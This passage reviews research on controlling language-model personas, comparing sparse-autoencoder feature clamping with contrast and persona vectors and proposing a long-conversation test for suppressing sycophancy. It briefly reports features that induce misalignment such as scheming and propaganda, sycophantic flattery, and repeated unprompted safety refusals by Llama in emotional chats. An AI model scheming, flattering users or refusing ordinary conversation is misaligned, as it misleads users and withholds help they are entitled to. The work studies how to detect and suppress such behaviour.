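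Removing a single feature may do very little. In a preliminary check, removing one rarely changed the behaviour associated with it. The researchers give two reasons: an SAE often splits one concept among two or three features, and a model can recover information at one token after it was removed at another. They chose to steer instead for this reason, but the same problem applies to suppressing a trait by clamping its feature to zero.

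Removing several features at once works better than removing one. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, subtracted the average activations of the original Llama 3.1 8B from those of a version trained on bad medical advice. They picked ten relevant features whose directions were among the closest to this difference, with cosines from 0.079 to 0.134. If these directions were orthogonal, they would account for only about 11% of the difference's squared length. Setting all ten features to zero at one layer still reduced misalignment substantially without making the answers incoherent. Some misalignment remained, as it did in Qwen 2.5 7B, so the ten features didn't account for all of it. Much of the rest of the difference may be unrelated to misalignment, since training on medical advice also changes a model in other ways.

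### An immersive state

*Many Are My Names* also describes features that separate speaking *as* a character from describing one, and calls the state behind them Immersive Simulation Mode. The clearest examples in Gemma are two features at layer 9. Feature 4360 is active briefly when a role-play or a requested story begins, and feature 133 stays active through stretches of a character's speech. Adding them makes the writing more literary, while subtracting both makes the model sound like an assistant trying to write a story.

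Feature 133 was active in every story and in nearly every prompt for three of the four roles, but in only 45% of prompts for the fourth, an English teacher, whose manner is closest to the assistant's. In the default setting, it was active in 4.3% of prompts, rising to 23% when the user expressed stress and 16% when the user expressed anger. When one user playfully called the model a digital oracle, Gemma began its reply by adjusting its "digital spectacles". With feature 133 subtracted, it just offered to help settle the argument the user had mentioned.

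The researchers then had another model play the user in ten-turn conversations, 12 emotional or playful and 12 neutral. In the emotional group, Gemma's immersive feature was active from the first reply, at about 72% of its usual role-play level on average. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B started at zero and reached the role-play level by the fourth turn. In neutral conversations, both features stayed close to zero. The Llama feature didn't always make the model theatrical. In three of the emotional conversations, the model repeatedly gave safety refusals instead.

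The researchers link this state to the drift that Lu and colleagues measured along the Assistant Axis. Emotional conversations also moved the models in that study away from their default. But the ten-turn experiment tracked only the features, so it doesn't show that the projection onto the axis fell at the same time.

A separate experiment supports the link more directly. The researchers steered with each feature at a quarter or half of a typical feature's peak activation, and measured how far this moved Gemma along their contrast vector between the assistant and the four roles. After correcting for the movement that random features with the same overlap would have caused, eleven narrative features, including the two immersive ones, still moved the model towards the roles when added and towards the assistant when subtracted. For five of the six features at layer 9, the effect was largest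 around layer 20, so later layers can turn a change in one feature into a change in the whole character.

### Holding one habit or a whole character

Clamping a feature is suited to fixing a problem that can be described precisely. If a company's chatbot ends every reply by asking whether the customer has any more questions, but its character is otherwise fine, it makes sense to try lowering the feature for that habit. Moving the model along the Assistant Axis would also change how grounded, transparent and flexible it is. If lowering one feature isn't enough, lowering a small group of features might be.

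A floor on the axis makes more sense than clamping features when the worry is that the model will depart from its usual persona in a way nobody has predicted. Vetter and colleagues found 25 features in four models that could cause misalignment alone, with results ranging from propaganda to scheming. Clamping each feature would require knowing about it beforehand and choosing a limit for it. A floor on the axis can act on any change that lowers the projection, whichever features cause it, but it also acts on harmless role-play.

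Sycophancy is broader than one habit but much narrower than a whole character, so it is harder to say which method suits it. A persona vector is the natural choice if the example texts are well matched, because it includes many of the relevant features without anyone having to list them. Using a group of SAE features lets someone leave out irrelevant ones, such as a formal tone, but may also miss parts of the trait that the dictionary describes badly. A single feature can be broad, like the assistant persona feature in GPT-4o, so it is worth first searching the dictionary for one that covers the trait.

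Putting a ceiling on the immersive features might limit drift more selectively than capping the axis. Llama's immersive feature was inactive in every default single-turn prompt in the study, so a ceiling at zero would not have changed any of those replies. It would act only when the model began to perform, whereas the axis cap probably adjusts many ordinary tokens. But the ceiling would also interfere with nearly every role-play or story a user asks for, so it would need a gate that detects such requests. It might also be too weak, since removing one feature usually has little effect. *Many Are My Names* tested subtracting the feature's direction but did not test a ceiling.

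## Which gives cleaner control of persona traits?

Published experiments don't yet show whether SAE features or contrast vectors give cleaner control. In the closest comparisons, SAE features usually damaged the text less, while contrast vectors sometimes changed the trait more. But these experiments added vectors instead of clamping, and they rarely matched the steering strength of the two methods.

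Control of a trait is clean if it passes four tests:

- The trait rises when someone turns it up and falls when they turn it down.
- The model's other traits stay the same.
- The model keeps its abilities and still writes coherently.
- The effect lasts through a long conversation.

A very weak intervention barely affects the model's other traits and abilities because it barely affects the model at all. A fair comparison must therefore adjust both methods so that they change the target trait by the same amount.

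### One SAE feature per trait

*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (January 2026) compares single SAE features with contrast vectors on the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). The model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step.

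To find features, the researchers had a language model write 500 pairs of sentences for each trait. Each pair describes one situation, such as a boss expecting a finished project by the end of the day, but one sentence continues with a conscientious reaction and the other with a careless one. The researchers looked for features that were active in many more sentences of one kind than the other. They then steered the model with each candidate and kept those that changed its answers as expected.

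The steering check was necessary because one candidate feature was active in 88% of the conscientious sentences and 10% of the careless ones, but adding or subtracting five times its maximum activation barely changed the model's answers. Automating the check was unreliable. A language model approved 286 of 723 candidates, but a panel of psychologists agreed with only 103 of those approvals.

The researchers chose one feature for each trait and added or subtracted its direction at five times the feature's maximum activation. For comparison, they added or subtracted twice the contrast vector at the same layer. The table shows how often the model then picked the high-trait answer on a multiple-choice personality test. The last column gives the share of questions that got no usable answer with the contrast vector.

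| Trait | Unsteered | SAE feature, up / down | Contrast vector, up / down | No usable answer, up / down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 71% | 78% / 63% | 81% / 42% | 1% / 1% |
| Conscientiousness | 87% | 90% / 83% | 72% / 76% | 7% / 20% |
| Extraversion | 45% | 66% / 40% | 30% / 14% | 8% / 14% |
| Neuroticism | 21% | 44% / 10% | 93% / 13% | 86% / 72% |
| Openness | 52% | 54% / 52% | 61% / 35% | 6% / 3% |

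When steered with SAE features, the model failed to give a usable answer to at most 6% of questions, compared with 2% to 4% when unsteered. The paper's main text lists a failure rate of roughly 20% for the contrast vector on both conscientiousness and extraversion, but the full results show 20% and 14% respectively, and only for downward steering. The contrast vector also lowered both traits even when the researchers steered to raise them. With the neuroticism vector, the model could hardly answer and sometimes repeated one sentence about feeling stuck.

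The contrast vector did better on the other two traits, agreeableness and openness. It moved agreeableness across a range of 39 percentage points, compared with 16 for the SAE feature, and the model still answered nearly every question. The SAE feature for openness had almost no effect.

The comparison didn't match the strengths of the two interventions. Features were set to five times their maximum and directions to twice the contrast vector. These are multiples of different units, and the paper doesn't report how far either intervention moved the model's activations. The neuroticism vector was clearly too strong, and a smaller multiple might have changed the trait without breaking the model.

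The SAE feature and the contrast vector happened to change the trait by similar amounts in two cases. When raising agreeableness, the contrast vector left 1% of questions without a usable answer, against 6% for the SAE feature. When lowering neuroticism, the contrast vector left 72%, against 6% for the SAE feature. Prompting moved extraversion and openness further than the SAE features did, and left at most 3% of questions without a usable answer.

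After changing one trait, the researchers tested the model's social skills but didn't score the other four traits. Raising the extraversion feature improved expressive skill from 0.45 to 0.52, but lowered ethical competence from 0.46 to 0.36 and goal regulation from 0.39 to 0.29. The paper presents such trade-offs as a success because psychologists have found similar ones in people. But for someone who only wants a chattier model, the drop in ethical competence is a serious side effect.

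These results may not carry over to clamping. In conscientious sentences, 86% of the conscientiousness feature's strongest activations were on full stops, perhaps because the feature sums up the sentence there. Adding the feature's direction affects every token, but clamping the feature below a ceiling would mostly affect the ends of sentences.

### Vectors built from several features

Another option is to combine several features into one vector and add it to the residual stream. Unlike an ordinary contrast vector, this vector includes only the chosen features. The method is not a clamp, because it adds the vector regardless of how active those features already are.

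In *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, Courtis and Hu (2026) took this approach with the same DeepSeek model. They ranked features by how much their activations differed between text high and low in a trait. They added the directions of features linked to the trait and subtracted those linked to its opposite. They used an automatic search to choose the strengths and the number of features, balancing trait expression against any loss in MMLU score. The best setting used 13 features for extraversion and 39 for conscientiousness.

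Judges then compared steered and unsteered journal entries in batches of 20. The table shows the share of batches in which they identified the steered text more than 80% of the time.

| Trait | AI judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 94% | 98% |
| Neuroticism | 92% | 95% |
| Agreeableness | 78% | 58% |
| Extraversion | 74% | 65% |
| Openness | 50% | 30% |

Courtis and Hu suggest that openness is hard to raise because language models already write in an open, curious way. That can't be the whole explanation, because the contrast vector in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* moved openness by 26 points in the same model. SAE features may also capture openness badly.

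Lowering traits had mixed results. Courtis and Hu measured how closely the generated text resembled samples high in each trait. Steering downwards reduced the resemblance for conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism but hardly affected agreeableness. For openness, text steered downwards resembled the high-trait samples more closely than text steered upwards. Courtis and Hu warn that this measure can't distinguish between discussing a trait and showing it.

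Coherence dropped sharply above a strength of about 20. At 30, an entry meant to sound neurotic contained fragments such as "The person talked project book". Courtis and Hu did not test a contrast vector or measure the effect on other traits. Their results show that groups of features can change a trait, but not that they do so more cleanly than a contrast vector.

Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Persona Control*, included a contrast vector. They had two small models play 26 characters and counted a character as correct only if the answers matched it on all five traits, which partly tests whether other traits stay unchanged. They built vectors from selected SAE features for 30 narrower traits, such as assertiveness, and added the ones relevant to each question.

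| Method | Qwen3 4B: characters correct | Qwen3 4B: faulty replies | Mistral 7B: characters correct | Mistral 7B: faulty replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 7.7% | 0.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Contrast vectors | 76.9% | 0.0% | 84.7% | 25.6% |
| Vectors from SAE features | 76.9% | 0.0% | 80.8% | 3.1% |
| Contrast vectors and prompt | 81.0% | 0.2% | 46.2% | 1.4% |
| Vectors from SAE features and prompt | 88.5% | 0.1% | 88.5% | 3.8% |

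Without a prompt, the two kinds of vector were about equally accurate, and in Mistral they differed by a single character. But the contrast vectors made a quarter of Mistral's replies faulty, including replies that were repetitive or out of character, compared with about 3% for the SAE-based vectors.

This is the best evidence that SAE features can give cleaner control, although the advantage appeared in only one of the two models. Tang and colleagues also trained the SAE-based vectors further to separate examples of each trait from their opposites, so some of the improvement may come from this training rather than from the SAE.

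### Is the residual stream to blame?

Persona vectors often make a model incoherent at high strengths. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) attribute this to adding the vectors to the residual stream, where everything the model has computed so far is mixed together. They tested six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones, in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

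Adding a trait reduced coherence faster than removing one. Except with the hallucination vector, MMLU scores stayed within 0.5% of normal even at strengths that made the model's writing incoherent, so they were a poor warning sign.

Izawa and colleagues then looked for the source of the personas. An attention layer has several heads, each of which carries its own information between tokens. For each head, they measured how its average output differed between responses with and without the persona, then calculated how much that contributed to the difference for the whole layer. In each model, the same three heads in one layer contributed most for all six personas. Switching off these heads in Qwen reduced the personas without lowering coherence or MMLU scores.

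They steered at different places and over a range of strengths. The table shows how well each method could control the trait while keeping coherence at 80 or above, and higher scores are better in every column. Comparing the methods this way is fairer than comparing them at one arbitrary strength each.

| Where they added the vector | Adding humour, Qwen | Removing humour, Llama | Adding hallucination, Llama |
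|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 17.8 | 40.7 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 94.0 | 56.3 |
| Attention output | 28.9 | 89.1 | 36.3 |
| The three heads | 60.7 | 100.0 | 38.5 |

Steering the attention heads worked best in 11 of 12 tests in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. In the other three Llama tests, which added the three safety-related traits, steering the residual stream after attention worked best.

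However, the algebra suggests that the place of intervention isn't what matters. If o_i is the output of head i and W_i is the matrix that writes it to the residual stream, the stream after attention is:

h + Σ o_i W_i

Adding a vector s_i to the output of each of the three heads changes this to:

h + Σ o_i W_i + (s_1 W_1 + s_2 W_2 + s_3 W_3)

The part in brackets is a fixed vector, and adding it directly to the residual stream at that point would give the later layers exactly the same input. So steering the heads is a form of residual-stream steering, and its advantage over the other vectors added at that point must come from a better direction.

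A contrast vector measured at the three heads includes only what those heads add, so it should pick up fewer irrelevant differences than one measured in the residual stream. If this explains the improvement, a floor or ceiling along the heads' combined direction might also be cleaner than one along an ordinary persona vector, but Izawa and colleagues tested only addition.

### Detecting a trait is easier than steering it

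Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as 406 fictional characters. They used linear regression to find directions in the model's activations that predicted the characters' Big Five scores. The directions also clearly separated adjectives associated with the high and low ends of each trait.

In a steering test, the model chose the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten about extraversion. Adding or subtracting the extraversion direction moved its choices from one end of the scale to the other. But when the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no effect. Steering also barely changed the model's answers to open-ended questions.

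Part of the weakness may come from the method. Frising and Balcells added the direction only at the last token of the prompt, whereas activation capping applies to every token. Regression also finds the combination of numbers that best predicts a score. Like an SAE's encoder, that combination may include corrections for other signals and so differ from the direction that makes the model express the trait. Prompts don't always have the stronger effect, since the cap that Lu and colleagues used often prevented harmful answers even when a prompt assigned the model a harmful character.

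Some traits are also hard to increase because the model already shows them. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes steering two open models with vectors for 53 traits. Exaggerated or undesirable styles, such as hyperbole and rudeness, were among the easiest to increase. For some traits the models showed by default, steering upwards had no effect or weakened the trait.

### Do other traits stay put?

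*PERSONA* (2026) directly measured spillover between traits. Steering with a vector for nervousness raised the model's nervousness score by 83.8 points and its carelessness score by 15.4. The two vectors had a correlation of about 0.6, so if spillover were proportional to this correlation, carelessness would have risen by about 50 points. Estimating side effects from the correlation between vectors can therefore overstate them.

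*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that forcing the Big Five directions to be perpendicular, to remove their overlap, made them much less effective, perhaps because the traits share something the model needs to express them. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) instead trains each new vector on activations that the earlier vectors have already changed. The resulting vectors were also nearly perpendicular, but the model could still express several traits at once.

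A combination of traits may also need its own direction. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, calculated contrast vectors for pairs of personality tendencies and tried to rebuild each one from the vectors for the two individual tendencies. The rebuilt vectors left out a substantial part of the originals. Clamping two traits separately may therefore miss some of what the model does when it shows both.

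### What would a fair test look like?

Nobody appears to have published a test of SAE feature clamping over long conversations. Activation capping has at least been tested on replayed conversations in which models had drifted. *Many Are My Names* reports the nearest equivalent for SAE features, an experiment that added features that bring back the assistant after the model had started playing another character. Three of the four features still worked, but only if the steering covered part of a later user message. A clamp that acts only while the model is writing its reply might therefore fail. The experiment didn't measure how long the effect lasted.

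A fair test would use one model, one layer and one clamping rule. Gemma 3 27B would be a reasonable choice, because it has public SAEs and Vetter and colleagues have already found persona features in it. Sycophancy would be a useful trait to reduce, with a ceiling as the rule. The experiment would need four versions of the clamp:

| Version | Direction | How it measures sycophancy | Reconstruction error |
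|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast clamp | Contrast vector | Projection | Not involved |
| Decoder clamp | Feature's decoder direction | Projection | Not involved |
| Feature clamp | Feature's decoder direction | Encoder | Kept |
| Lossy feature clamp | Feature's decoder direction | Encoder | Dropped |

Each version differs from the one above it in one way, so comparing neighbouring rows would show how much the direction, the encoder and the lost reconstruction error each matter. The experiment would also need the original model, the model running on unedited SAE reconstructions, and a version instructed not to flatter.

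Before the long conversations, the researchers would adjust each ceiling on separate prompts until all the clamps reduced sycophancy by the same amount. A ceiling on a feature can't go below zero. If a ceiling of zero reduced sycophancy by only 10%, they would have to adjust the other clamps to a 10% reduction too, and they would report the feature clamp's limited range as a finding.

The conversations could last 50 turns and cover emotional support, philosophy, coding and fiction. Some should reuse fixed user messages, so that every version receives the same input, and others should let a simulated user respond freely. Some should also include compaction, where software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, because *ContextEcho* found that this doesn't reliably reset drift. With about 200 conversations per version, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting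 a difference if one version flattered the user in 10% of conversations and another did so in 20%.

*SPASM* (2026) tracks drift by asking the model the same questions before and during a conversation, converting each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and measuring how far the vector has moved. This detects any change, good or bad, so judges who don't know which clamp was on would also need to score sycophancy and the other traits. Researchers could also copy the conversation at several points and test the copies on mathematics, instruction-following, coherence and role-play without affecting the original.

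If clamping one layer proved too weak, researchers could clamp a block of layers, as Lu and colleagues had to. This would be harder with SAE features than with directions, because each layer has its own SAE and researchers would have to find a matching sycophancy feature in each one.

I expect the feature clamp to cause fewer off-target effects, because a ceiling does nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive. I also expect that the contrast clamp can remove more of the flattery, because sycophancy is probably spread over many features.
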